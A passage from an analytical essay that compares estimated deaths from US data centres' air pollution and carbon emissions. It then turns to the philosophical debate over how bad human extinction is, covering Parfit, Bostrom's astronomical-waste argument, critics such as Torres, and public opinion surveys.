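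Many of the deaths were far from any large cluster of data centres. Most of the demand came from northern Virginia and Texas, but death rates there were about half those in most Midwestern states, according to MIT Climate Portal's *Study reveals data centers’ long-distance damage to air quality*. Generators that respond to demand in Virginia are often in the Ohio Valley, which has more old coal and gas plants. The Midwest also has a lot of ammonia in the air, so the same emissions form more particles there.

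Published accounts of the study differ on which states had the highest death rates per person. MIT Climate Portal lists Iowa, Nevada, South Dakota and Kansas. In the Newsweek article *Data centers linked to hundreds of premature US deaths*, Edwards (2026) puts Nebraska and Iowa near the top and also mentions Kansas and South Dakota. Nebraska fits better than Nevada with the finding that effects were strongest in the Midwest. Total deaths were highest in densely populated parts of the Northeast, Mid-Atlantic and Midwest.

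Han, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Health-Informed Computing*, used the average method for the same year. They divided the country into 14 grid regions and calculated data centres' share of the electricity in each. Then they removed that share of every power plant's emissions in the EPA's screening model and estimated how many fewer people would die. Grid power accounted for 401 deaths (294 to 508). Data centres' backup diesel generators, which are also run regularly for testing, accounted for another 32.

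Roughly three quarters of the gap between the two studies' estimates, 401 and 650 deaths, comes from a difference in method. Chen and colleagues count the plants that respond to demand from data centres, and these plants are dirtier than average. Edwards reports that data centres used 3.8 per cent of US electricity generation in 2023 but caused 5.3 per cent of the deaths from electricity generation in Chen and colleagues' study. If data centres had caused deaths in proportion to their electricity use, the total would have been about 466.

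Han and colleagues project that the electricity used by computing will cause between 705 and 1,262 deaths a year by 2028, depending on how fast demand grows. In the higher-growth scenario, electricity use reaches 580 TWh, more than three times the 2023 level. The projected harm in that scenario is 1,262 deaths (range 947 to 1,576), about 600,000 cases of asthma symptoms, and a total health cost of $20.9 billion. The power plant emissions in their model reflect regulations as of May 2018, so later changes in the rules or the grid could raise or lower the projection.

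They call the national effect "modest", which is fair. In 2023, data centres accounted for 1.3 per cent of the health costs of burning fuel in American power plants, factories and buildings. The World Health Organization attributed about 94,000 American deaths to outdoor air pollution in 2019, and 650 is 0.7 per cent of that. But the cost per household varies widely around the national average of $47. In the worst-affected county it was about seven times the average and about 200 times the cost in the least affected one. Several of the worst-affected counties are in West Virginia, where coal plants help to supply data centres in neighbouring Virginia.

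### Turbines in Southaven

Connecting a large data centre to the grid can take years, so some companies generate their own power. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, an AI data centre near Memphis, runs on gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, close to the Tennessee border. The turbines' total capacity reached about 1.8 gigawatts by July 2026, more than that of the largest American nuclear reactor. Mississippi regulators classed the turbines as temporary mobile equipment and exempted them from the emission limits in a power plant permit.

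The nearest recently active official monitor for nitrogen dioxide, one of the nitrogen oxides, is about 25 kilometres from the turbines. For *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore used measurements from two satellites. They calculated the difference between nitrogen dioxide levels within five kilometres of the turbines and levels 10 to 20 kilometres away. From April to July 2026, this difference was higher than on the same days and hours in 2024 and 2025, by an amount equal to about 49 per cent of the earlier local level. Among 656 urban locations across the country, no other had such an unusual increase in any year since 2020.

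The evidence that the turbines caused this is strong. The increase became larger as the turbine fleet grew, extended downwind, and was largest in weak winds, when pollution stays near its source. Construction at the site before the turbines arrived had produced no such change. Two nearby power plants could explain the increase only if their emissions were about 75 times as high as they reported.

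The satellites measured only pollution, so Qiang and colleagues estimated deaths separately. They calculated the fleet's emissions from each turbine's model and running time, then put them into an air-quality model, which gave about 4.4 premature deaths a year. A second model gave 6.0, and a newer estimate of the risk from PM2.5 raised the first result to about 8.5. All these numbers leave out ozone, soot and other particles the turbines emit directly, and direct effects of nitrogen dioxide such as childhood asthma, so the full toll is probably higher.

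The people most exposed to the nitrogen dioxide mostly live in different places from the people who die from the particles. About 116,000 people live in the nitrogen dioxide hotspot. Two thirds of them are in Tennessee, 76 per cent are Black and 27 per cent are below the poverty line. The particles take hours to form, and about half of the deaths they cause are more than 150 kilometres away. Only 18 per cent of the deaths are in Mississippi, which authorised the turbines.

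Most of this harm is avoidable. Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) removes most of the nitrogen oxides from exhaust gas, and 14 turbines in the fleet already had it. The units without it produced about 98 per cent of the fleet's nitrogen oxides, and fitting it to them would prevent about 88 per cent of the deaths. On a new turbine that runs for 30 years, the benefits are 1.49 to 1.62 times the cost, but over a single year at one site they are 0.18 times the cost. If a state counted only harm within Mississippi, the benefits would be less than a third of the cost even over 30 years. Regulators who considered only a single year at one site, or only one state, would therefore reject a measure whose benefits exceed its cost when counted over the turbine's life and for everyone it protects.

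Connecting the data centre to the grid wouldn't necessarily save lives. Per unit of electricity, nitrogen oxides from the turbines do 3.6 times as much damage as those from the grid plants that would otherwise supply the power. But some of those plants burn coal, and when Qiang and colleagues also counted sulphur dioxide and directly emitted particles, the turbines and the grid plants did about equal damage. If every turbine had selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust, the turbines would do less damage than the grid plants.

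Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Analyzing air pollution health economic risks from AI data centers* describes a case similar to Southaven's in a densely populated part of Virginia, where researchers estimate that pollution from a data centre's own gas turbines causes 3.4 to 6.5 deaths a year. Planned gas capacity for supplying American data centres directly nearly doubled in the first half of 2026, to 189 gigawatts. Developers won't build all of it, and much of what they do build will have better pollution controls than the Southaven turbines.

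### Why the totals differ

Muller's headline estimate is the largest, at $24.6 billion of damage from about 2,800 US data centres in 2025. Of this, $20.0 billion is the cost of greenhouse gases, at about $190 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and $4.59 billion comes from air pollution. For air pollution, Muller counts only deaths and values each at about $10 million, which implies roughly 460 deaths. The $20.9 billion that Han and colleagues project for 2028 is not directly comparable with Muller's total, because it consists entirely of health costs from air pollution.

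| Study | What it covers | Which plants it counts | Premature deaths a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and colleagues | Grid power for US data centres, 2023 | Marginal | 650 |
| Han and colleagues | Grid power and backup generators, 2023 | Average | 433 |
| Han and colleagues | The same, 2028, high growth | Average | 1,262 |
| Muller | US data centres, including cryptocurrency mining, 2025 | Average | About 460 |
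| Qiang and colleagues | One fleet of turbines, 2026 | The turbines themselves | 4.4 to 8.5 |

Muller estimates that data centres use 251 TWh of electricity. The 2023 estimate by Han and colleagues is lower, at 176 TWh, partly because a fifth of Muller's total is cryptocurrency mining. More electricity should mean more deaths, but Muller counts only deaths from PM2.5, not ozone. The two studies also use different emissions data and different estimates of how dangerous the particles are.

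The choice of risk function matters more than any other in Muller's air pollution estimate. A steeper function adds $6.1 billion to the damage, which more than doubles the air pollution part and implies about 1,070 deaths. The newer risk function nearly doubled the Southaven estimate too. Chen and colleagues' range of 469 to 557 particle deaths is therefore too narrow to cover all the uncertainty. Several hundred deaths a year is a sound estimate for the United States in the mid-2020s, and more than a thousand is possible.

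None of these studies covers the half of the world's data centres outside the United States. Where these rely on coal plants near large cities, pollution from generating each unit of electricity could kill more people than it does in the United States.

### How much carbon dioxide American data centres cause

In *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2024) give a widely quoted estimate that the electricity used by 2,132 US data centres produced 105.59 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in the year to August 2024. They assumed that each centre ran at 75 per cent of its capacity, which gave a total of 192.64 TWh, and multiplied this by an average of 548 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, 48 per cent above the national average. A 2026 study by Guidi and colleagues, which covers only 403 of the largest facilities,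 found an almost identical average of 545 grams and a total of 37 to 54 million tonnes.

*Small Modular Electrochemical Containers for Decarbonization of AI Data Centers* reports a much lower estimate from the US Department of Energy, 61 million tonnes for 2023. Spread over 176 TWh, that is about 350 grams per kilowatt-hour. The two estimates have fairly similar figures for data centres' electricity use, so they differ mainly in emissions per kilowatt-hour.

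The lower figure is more plausible. In the 2026 study, coal supplies 15.2 per cent of the electricity and gas 38.2 per cent, and nearly all the rest is nuclear or renewable. With the emission factors of Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, about 930 grams per kilowatt-hour for coal and about 400 for gas, this mix should average around 295 grams. Dirtier plants could raise that somewhat, but not to 545 grams.

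A passage in the 2026 study suggests a likely explanation. It labels the carbon intensity of the grid region that includes Virginia as a "combustion" figure, which normally means emissions per kilowatt-hour from plants that burn fuel. Applying that figure to all electricity, including nuclear and wind power, would nearly double the estimated emissions. The 2024 study seems to have the same problem. Fossil fuels supplied about 56 per cent of the electricity it covered, and 56 per cent of 105.59 million tonnes is 59 million, very close to the official estimate.

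By coincidence, 105 million tonnes is a reasonable figure for 2025. Dividing Muller's $20.0 billion of climate damage by $190 per tonne gives that amount, and Muller's emission rates do include power plants that burn no fuel. But Muller's estimate covers more electricity and includes cryptocurrency mines, which cause a quarter of the total damage.

Emissions could rise much further. *Flexible data centers reduce power system costs but can increase emissions* compares the power system of 2030 with and without the expected growth in data centres. The growth adds 47 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in the Mid-Atlantic region, 55 million in Texas and 46 million on the western grid. The total is 148 million tonnes, more than twice the official estimate of what all American data centres emitted in 2023.

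### From tonnes to deaths

Bressler's mortality cost of carbon makes it possible to turn these emissions into deaths. For the official 2023 estimate, on the path to 4.1 °C of warming:

61,000,000 tonnes × 0.000226 deaths per tonne ≈ 13,800 deaths by 2100

That is about 21 times the 650 deaths from air pollution in the same year. If the world limits warming to 2.4 °C, the total falls to about 6,500, still ten times the deaths from air pollution. The 105 million tonnes for 2025 would cause about 23,700 deaths on the hotter path and 11,200 on the cooler one.

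The calculation applies the number of deaths per tonne emitted in 2020 to later years. It also treats other greenhouse gases from power plants as carbon dioxide, which makes little difference because carbon dioxide makes up nearly all of the total. Finally, it uses average emissions, though the effect of data centres depends on marginal emissions, those from the extra electricity generated to supply them. If gas plants had supplied all 176 TWh in 2023, emissions would have been about 71 million tonnes and deaths about 16,000. More coal power would raise the number of deaths, and new solar farms would lower it.

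The mortality rate is a much larger source of doubt. For the 2023 emissions, Bressler's low and high values give a range from 10,000 lives saved to 41,000 lost. It is far less doubtful that particles from coal and gas plants kill people. The particles kill mostly Americans within a few years, while the deaths from carbon dioxide are spread over the whole world and come mainly late in the century. Counting all these deaths gives the best idea of the total harm, but a public health official in Iowa has good reason to worry about the particles first.

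The difference between the two harms looks far smaller in money than in deaths, so the money figures alone give little idea of how many of the expected deaths come from carbon dioxide. In Muller's estimate for 2025, greenhouse gases do about 4.4 times as much damage as air pollution. On Bressler's hotter path, they cause about 50 times as many deaths. Even if all $20.0 billion of climate damage came from deaths, it would amount to only about $840,000 for each of the 23,700 deaths, compared with the $10 million that Muller uses for a death from air pollution. Much of this gap probably comes from discounting deaths that are decades away and from placing lower values on the lives of people in poorer countries. The $190 figure also rests on different forecasts of damage from Bressler's.

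Worldwide, one year's emissions, the IEA's 182 million tonnes, would cause about 41,000 deaths by 2100 on the hotter path and 19,000 on the cooler one. Each further year of emissions would add more deaths. The higher estimate is 0.005 per cent of the 820 million deaths that would count as a global catastrophe by the 10 per cent standard, so the industry could grow many times over without coming near that threshold.

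These numbers use the IEA's estimate of emissions, and some published figures are far higher. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid repeat an estimate that data centres produce 2.5 to 3.7 per cent of the world's greenhouse gases. That would be well over a billion tonnes a year, at least seven times the IEA's figure. The electricity use the IEA describes could not produce that much.

### Savings and benefits from AI

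Defenders of the industry argue that AI could prevent more emissions than it causes. It can help grid operators predict wind and sunshine, help factories waste less heat, and find shorter routes for lorries. In its 2025 report *Energy and AI*, the IEA estimated that wide use of existing applications could cut energy-related emissions in 2035 by about 5 per cent. Data centres account for about 0.5 per cent of such emissions today.

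But this is an estimate of what could happen if companies and governments adopted these tools widely, and the IEA warned that nothing currently ensures they will. The emissions from data centres are already happening. Cheaper transport and production can also lead people to transport and produce more, and oil companies can use AI to find and extract more oil. A saving in one place also probably should not excuse emissions in another when the two are separate decisions. A program that cuts a factory's fuel use may need very little computing, and the factory could use it whether or not someone builds another large data centre that runs on coal power.

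Muller compares the damage with AI's economic benefits instead. If AI accounts for 15 per cent of data centres' electricity, as an earlier IEA estimate suggests, its share of the damage in 2025 is $3.7 billion. That equals 2.4 per cent of the economic gain if AI raises US output by 0.5 per cent, and about 12 per cent if AI raises it by only 0.1 per cent. Muller calls these calculations provisional, and the gains are assumptions, not measurements. AI's share of data centres' electricity has probably grown since the IEA estimate.

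Even so, the benefits of AI may well be much larger than the damage from its electricity. That would be a good argument against shutting data centres down, but it does little to justify the pollution, because companies could get nearly all of the benefits with cleaner power. The people who gain are also often not the people who are harmed. For example, AI might make a bank in New York more productive while a household in West Virginia breathes the particles from generating its electricity.

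Companies can also reduce the harm by changing where and when they run their computing, although lower carbon emissions don't guarantee better health. Han and colleagues simulated moving work between 13 American sites of a large technology company. Choosing sites to protect health cut the estimated health cost by 26 per cent, from $393 million to $290 million, and lowered carbon dioxide emissions by just under 1 per cent. Choosing sites to cut carbon dioxide lowered those emissions by 7 per cent but raised the health cost by 3 per cent. The results differ because a tonne of sulphur dioxide does far more damage upwind of a city, whereas the damage from carbon dioxide is the same wherever it is emitted. Shifting work to different times of day can also increase total emissions, as it did in some of the cases modelled in *Flexible data centers reduce power system costs but can increase emissions*,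 because it kept inflexible plants running for longer even as it made room for more renewable power.

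## What extinction adds to the deaths of billions

Extinction would kill 8.2 billion people, about a hundred times as many as climate change would kill by 2100 in Bressler's projection for 4.1 °C of warming. Yet most philosophers who give priority to preventing extinction think those deaths are the smaller part of what humanity would lose. Derek Parfit made the best-known argument for this view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

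### Peace, near-extinction and extinction

Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Nearly everyone would agree that each outcome is worse than the one before, but people disagree about how much worse. Parfit expected most people to see a bigger difference between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent, but he believed that the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

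A war that killed 99 per cent of today's population would leave 82 million people alive. A war that killed everyone would therefore add 82 million deaths, almost exactly the number that Bressler projects climate change would cause by 2100 on the hottest path. If extinction is far worse than near-extinction, the extra deaths can't be the main reason.

Parfit's reason was that survivors of near-extinction could still have almost all of civilisation's possible history ahead of them. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If civilisation is 5,000 years old and could last a billion years, its history so far is equivalent to about the first 0.4 seconds of a day.

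He thought classical utilitarians would agree because of the happiness that extinction would prevent. He thought people who see little value in a mere sum of happiness but care about science, the arts and progress towards a just world would agree too, because they would expect the highest achievements to come in future centuries. So the argument doesn't depend on utilitarianism, though it assumes that the future would be long and worth having.

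It also requires that the survivors recover. Let D be the badness of everyone alive dying, F the value of the future that peace would allow, and p the chance that the survivors of near-extinction regain that future. Then:

- The gap between peace and near-extinction is 0.99D + (1 − p)F.
- The gap between near-extinction and extinction is 0.01D + pF.

The gap between the two wars is larger only if (2p − 1)F is greater than 0.98D. If the future is worth ten times as much as everyone now alive, the chance of recovery must be above about 55 per cent. If that chance is below 50 per cent, Parfit's conclusion fails however valuable the future is, because near-extinction would already have destroyed most of the future's expected value. Whether 82 million scattered people could rebuild depends on farming, disease and technology, so moral philosophy can't settle it.

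### Going extinct and being extinct

The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of longtermism, distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Almost everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it involved suffering or early death. People disagree about whether the absence of people afterwards would also be bad.

In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) sorts positions on whether extinction would be bad into equivalence, further-loss and pro-extinctionist views. Suppose everyone freely decides not to have children, and the last person dies peacefully at 95. On an equivalence view, extinction is only as bad as the way it happens, so this ending would not be bad. On a further-loss view, something of great value would still be lost. Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if there were no people, usually because nobody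 would suffer.

Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too soon. The main difference from extinction is that other people will outlive them. Philosophers have offered several explanations of why that matters, which lead to different rankings of extinction against other harms.

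### Lives that would never begin

Total utilitarians count every happy life that extinction prevents as a loss, and Bostrom's most conservative estimate implies more than a million future lives for each person now alive. On this view, extinction is vastly worse than a war that kills 99 per cent of people, if the survivors recover. It is also worse than any realistic number of smaller harms, unless those harms also change the long-term future.

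Torres objects that this treats a birth that never happens as the same kind of loss as a death. In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres imagines one person who hides a bomb that will kill a million people in a thousand years, and another who invents a technology that will prevent a million births at that time. If the lost well-being is the same, a total utilitarian should regard the two results as equally bad. Torres thinks the two results are nothing alike, because only the bomb has victims. So someone can care deeply about people who will live in the distant future without thinking it would be bad if no one lived then.

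*On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2020) defends the importance of the lives that extinction would prevent against the objection that nobody can have an interest in being brought into existence. It draws on Parfit's later idea that existing can be good for a person even though it isn't better for that person than never existing, since someone who never exists isn't badly off. If that is right, the prevented lives may count for something, though perhaps for less than the lives of people who already exist.

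Parfit knew it was hard to say how much future people count. If extra happy lives always add value without limit, then a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than ten billion people who all live very well. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Judging the future by average well-being avoids it but has other absurd results. In one of his examples, a disease makes nearly everyone outside France sterile, and the French become slightly worse off. Average well-being is still higher than it would have been with billions of happy but less fortunate people elsewhere, so by that standard the disease was a good thing. In the book, Parfit never found a theory that solved these problems. His claim about extinction may still be true, but we don't know the exact size of the loss.

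Even people who accept that lost lives matter this much can disagree with Bostrom about priorities. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that focusing only on existential risk would make sense if nearly all likely futures were either extremely good or close to worthless. If many fall in between, people can also do a lot for the long term by making a surviving civilisation better.

### The people who die and grieve

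The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues that extinction would be wrong because of what it would do to people who exist. They might suffer, die early, or despair at knowing that nobody would follow them. Finneron-Burns relies on contractualism, a theory associated with T. M. Scanlon, which holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Someone who never exists can't reject a principle, so on this view the lost future lives don't count.

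On this view, extinction is only slightly worse than near-extinction, because it kills another 82 million people and the last generation has the added distress of being the last. But near-extinction leaves survivors who grieve for nearly everyone they knew and may go hungry for years, so in that respect it could be worse than extinction.

Extinction also loses most of its special priority over smaller harms under contractualism. In Scanlon's version of the theory, people compare individual complaints one at a time and don't add them together. A woman in Ohio who dies from power-plant soot has as strong a complaint as someone of her age who dies in a war that kills everyone. Contractualists disagree, though, about how to treat harms that give millions of people a tiny extra risk, as most air pollution does. Someone who cares only about existing people but adds up their deaths would still rank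 extinction above every smaller toll, but would consider 82 million deaths from heat as bad as the 82 million that separate near-extinction from extinction.

This position explains well why a violent extinction would be terrible, but it accounts less well for the loss many people feel there would be if humanity chose to end peacefully. Finneron-Burns has to say that this feeling is mistaken, or that it is really about the distress of the last generation.

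### Humanity as something worth keeping

Johann Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, explains that feeling differently. He argues that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. People think of great works of art, such as cathedrals, in a similar way. They want to preserve them but don't conclude that the world should contain as many as possible. Frick's account therefore suits people who think that adding another happy person to the world is neither good nor bad in itself.

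Frick's view treats extinction as far worse than a near-extinction with 82 million survivors, because those survivors would keep humanity going. But on this view the value of humanity doesn't grow with each extra person, so there is no enormous number to weigh against present deaths. The view doesn't specify how to compare a small reduction in extinction risk with cleaner air for millions of people, so anyone who accepts it still has to judge that.

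*Why prevent human extinction?* (2024) argues against adding a final value of humanity to the welfare of future people, because the two will sometimes conflict. Suppose humanity could survive only if nearly all future people were miserable. If humanity's final value is great enough to justify that misery, the view seems cruel. If even modest misery outweighs it, it adds little to the case for survival.

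Samuel Scheffler argues instead from what people care about now. He asks readers to imagine that they will live out their normal lives but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. Cancer research, political reform and much else would seem to lose their point. Near-extinction would ruin many of these projects too, but survivors could resume some of them. His argument therefore also implies that extinction would be much worse than near-extinction, without counting the people who might live over a billion years.

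Reasons based on attachments may not support survival forever. Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong the species will come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He thinks impartial reasons will probably favour ending humanity eventually, so our descendants may face a tragic conflict between the two kinds of reason. His view is very different from the claim that extinction would be the worst possible crime whenever it happened.

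### The dispute over "mere ripples"

In 2002, Bostrom described past disasters as "mere ripples", including both world wars, the Black Death, smallpox and AIDS. He called these events tragic for the people they affected, but he was judging them by their effect on humanity as a whole. Even 50 million deaths are a tiny fraction of trillions of possible lives.

Torres used the phrase as the title of a short book, *Were the Great Tragedies of History "Mere Ripples"?*, and objected that a view on which the Holocaust barely matters is badly wrong. Bostrom also wrote that a disaster humanity could recover from would be "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Avital Balwit, a researcher at the institute Bostrom directed, pointed out that in his next sentence he suggests seeing both the collapse of civilisation and an existential catastrophe as "unimaginably bad". Torres replied that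 this qualification does "virtually zero work" in Bostrom's thinking.

Balwit is right about Bostrom's stated attitude, and Torres is largely right about what Bostrom's argument implies. A person can sincerely call a massacre unimaginably bad and still give nothing to prevent the next one. Bostrom's 2013 warning against "feel-good projects" lends some support to that choice, at least for altruists who want to do the most good.

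Haydn Belfield (2021), in *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, concedes that many of the criticisms of Bostrom are fair but argues that newer accounts avoid them, especially Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. Ord's case doesn't rest on total utilitarianism, because he also appeals to virtue, obligations to past generations and the conservation of what humanity has inherited. It doesn't require space settlement or simulated minds, because trillions of people could live on Earth. It also doesn't depend on minute probabilities, since Ord puts existential risk this century at one in six and Belfield thinks good policies could reduce it by 1 to 10 per cent.

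Belfield shows that someone can prioritize existential risk without Bostrom's more unusual assumptions. But the reply does less to answer the complaint that this priority reduces recoverable disasters to ripples. Ord defines existential catastrophe by the destruction of humanity's potential, and a war from which humanity recovers leaves most of that potential intact. The war's victims may matter more in Ord's account than in Bostrom's, because Ord counts several kinds of moral reason, but a recoverable disaster still ranks far below extinction.

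It is also too soon to know whether Bostrom is right that the worst disasters did not affect humanity's long-term fate. The Second World War produced nuclear weapons, which are now among the main risks that his field studies. Adrian Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) describes how scientists at Los Alamos checked whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later reportedly said that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million. The physics showed that the danger was not real, and Kent thinks no meaningful calculation could have produced that figure. But if the report is accurate, the war made a senior scientist willing to accept what he believed was a real chance of killing everyone.

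### How much a tiny risk costs

Kent's main subject was a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Some people feared that it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the Earth into strange matter. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to rule this out. They also used astronomical evidence to calculate upper limits on the risk. One group calculated a bound of 2 in 100 million over ten years and called this bound "safe and stringent".

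Kent multiplied that limit by the 6 billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. Nobody would have authorised the experiment if it had been certain to kill 120 people. A more cautious limit from another group allowed 60,000 expected deaths. Both figures are upper limits, and the real risk was probably zero. Kent complained that scientists had presented the limits as reassuring without asking how large the loss would be. British rules for nuclear waste, applied consistently, would require the yearly risk of killing everyone to be below about one in a thousand trillion.

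The argument is persuasive, and it doesn't depend on any view about future people. Kent assumed only that the deaths of N people are at least N times as bad as one death, and that society should worry about a gamble at least as much as about its average result. But the same reasoning also applies to smaller harms. The 650 premature deaths that Chen and colleagues attribute to the electricity used by American data centres in 2023 equal the expected deaths from a 1 in 13 million chance of extinction. Anyone who thinks a collider with that risk would be unacceptable has a reason to take the 650 deaths seriously too.

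Kent also argued for counting future generations, which makes the acceptable risk millions of times smaller. He recognised that this argument depends on whether killing everyone is far worse than killing almost everyone, and wrote that there had been too little debate to know what most people thought.

### What the public thinks

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested a version of Parfit's comparison on the public. Participants ranked no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said which of the two gaps was greater. The researchers chose 80 per cent instead of Parfit's 99 to make recovery more plausible. With 99 per cent, even fewer people would probably have chosen the gap between near-extinction and extinction, because it would contain fewer deaths and the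 survivors would be less likely to recover.

In the main study, the researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to five groups. One group saw the plain question. The other four each saw a version with one change: the victims were zebras, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them, the researchers asked participants to remember the long-term consequences, or survival led to a very long utopian future without war, crime or depression. The researchers repeated the study with 855 Americans, and ran the plain and utopian versions with 196 Oxford students and 71 people who called existential risk their most important cause.

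The table gives the percentage of people who found extinction uniquely bad, meaning they thought the gap between near-extinction and extinction was the greater one. It leaves out people who did not give the expected ranking.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain question | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | – | – |
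| Sterilisation | 47 | 29 | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| Utopian future | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

Parfit was right about how most people judge extinction. The zebra results suggest that sympathy for human victims draws attention to the immediate deaths. Sterilisation, which kills nobody, had a similar effect in Britain, but the increase in America was smaller and not statistically significant. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect the long term. They also found that people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, and suggest that careful thought may lead people towards Parfit's view.

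That is possible, but the evidence for it is weak. Participants asked in bold type to consider the long term may have guessed which answer the researchers expected, and even then only half of the British group and two fifths of the American group agreed with Parfit. The large majorities agreed with him only when the question described a future better than today "in every conceivable way", which few people would expect. In a separate American sample, participants on average expected the future to be only slightly better than the present. The results fit Parfit's argument in that the loss depends on how good the future would be, but they don't show that most people would accept his conclusion about the future they expect.

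*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) compared extinction with ordinary public problems. Between 66 and 70 per cent of people in three American and Chinese samples thought extinction within a century would be bad, and most of the rest thought it neither good nor bad. The reasons Americans endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who die, so ordinary people's reasons include several of the philosophers' explanations.

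When the researchers asked about extinction by itself, 63 per cent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's highest priority. But when another American group ranked it among eight issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The typical American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent but said it would have to be 30 per cent for prevention to be the top priority.

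Coleman and colleagues then taught some participants to multiply the probability of a disaster by its size. Most learned the method, but they gave extinction no more priority than people without the training. The researchers could not tell whether these priorities were simply hard to change or reflected moral reasons that the surveys missed, such as a stronger duty to people suffering now. Public rankings can't show which priority is right, but they do show that people can think extinction very bad and preventable and still want to put hospitals first.

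### A practical reason to focus on extinction

Researchers may also concentrate on extinction because it is easier to collaborate on. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) focus on extinction rather than all global catastrophes because of its "relative concreteness, and agreeability". Computer scientists could argue for a long time about which social upheavals count as catastrophes, but they know what it would mean for everyone to die, and most of them want to prevent it. Many precautions against extinction would also help against lesser disasters.

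This is a sensible way to define a research project. The surveys broadly support the point about agreement, although about a third of respondents did not call extinction bad. But Critch and Krueger compare extinction with other speculative disasters, and their reasons don't apply to harms that are already happening. Deaths from heat and soot are at least as concrete as extinction, and few people would deny that they are bad. Critch and Krueger don't claim otherwise. Their preface explains that they left out other problems with AI to keep the work focused, and that they were not judging how important those problems are.

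## Multiplying small probabilities by vast futures

Parfit's comparison is about how bad extinction would be if it happened, not how much to give up for a small reduction in the chance of it. Nick Bostrom calculates the value of such a reduction by multiplying the size of the future by the change in probability. The product can be so large that a reduction too small to detect outweighs millions of present deaths.

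### Four premises

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, set out the argument, and he restated it in 2013 with different numbers. It has four premises:

1. If humanity avoids extinction, the future could contain an enormous number of worthwhile lives.
2. Each of those lives adds to the value of the outcome, whoever lives it and whenever.
3. People today can lower the chance of extinction, at least slightly.
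4. People who want to do the most good should choose the option with the highest expected value.

If all four are true, lowering the chance of extinction by a tiny amount does more good than almost anything else a person could do.

Bostrom based his estimate of the future's size on the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. It has roughly ten trillion (10¹³) stars. If each star could support ten billion people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time, and every second of delay in settling it would mean the loss of more than ten trillion possible lives. If computers could run simulated minds with experiences like ours, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

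Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, although these numbers seem to favour faster technological progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a tiny share of that time, while extinction wastes all of it. By his estimate, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. He therefore argued that a utilitarian's priority "number one, two, three and four" should be to reduce existential risk.

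The argument relies on only part of utilitarianism. Bostrom allows that relationships, character or beauty might matter as well as happiness, as long as a large part of what matters adds up across people and keeps its value over time. He thinks the conclusion could still hold if the future were discounted somewhat. A steady discount of 1 per cent a year would undermine it, because a billion years of human life would then count for about as much as 100 undiscounted years.

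### 10¹⁶ lives and 10⁵⁴ life-years

In 2013, Bostrom began with a future that involves no space travel. A billion people live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, which makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. He then supposed that someone reduces existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 100 million:

10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

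By this arithmetic, lowering existential risk by 1 in 100 million is worth 100 million lives, so it would do more good than preventing all 83 million deaths in Bressler's projection for 4.1 °C of warming.

The same paper contains a much larger number, 10⁵⁴, whose unit is easy to mistake. It counts years of subjective experience in simulated brains, and at a century per life it comes to 10⁵² lives. Bostrom supposed that this estimate had only a 1 per cent chance of being correct, and considered a cut in risk of a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰:

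10⁵² lives × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

He wrote that the cut would be worth "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", which is 10²⁰ lives. This is true if it means "at least", but it is ten billion times smaller than his own result. Correcting the figure doesn't change the argument, which is a reason to be wary of sums like this one. If an error that large makes no difference to the conclusion, the arithmetic is a poor check on the premises.

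Bostrom turned the argument into a rule of thumb called maxipok, under which people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He distinguished it from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible result is least bad. No policy can rule out extinction, so every option has the same worst result, and maximin would favour enjoying whatever time is left.

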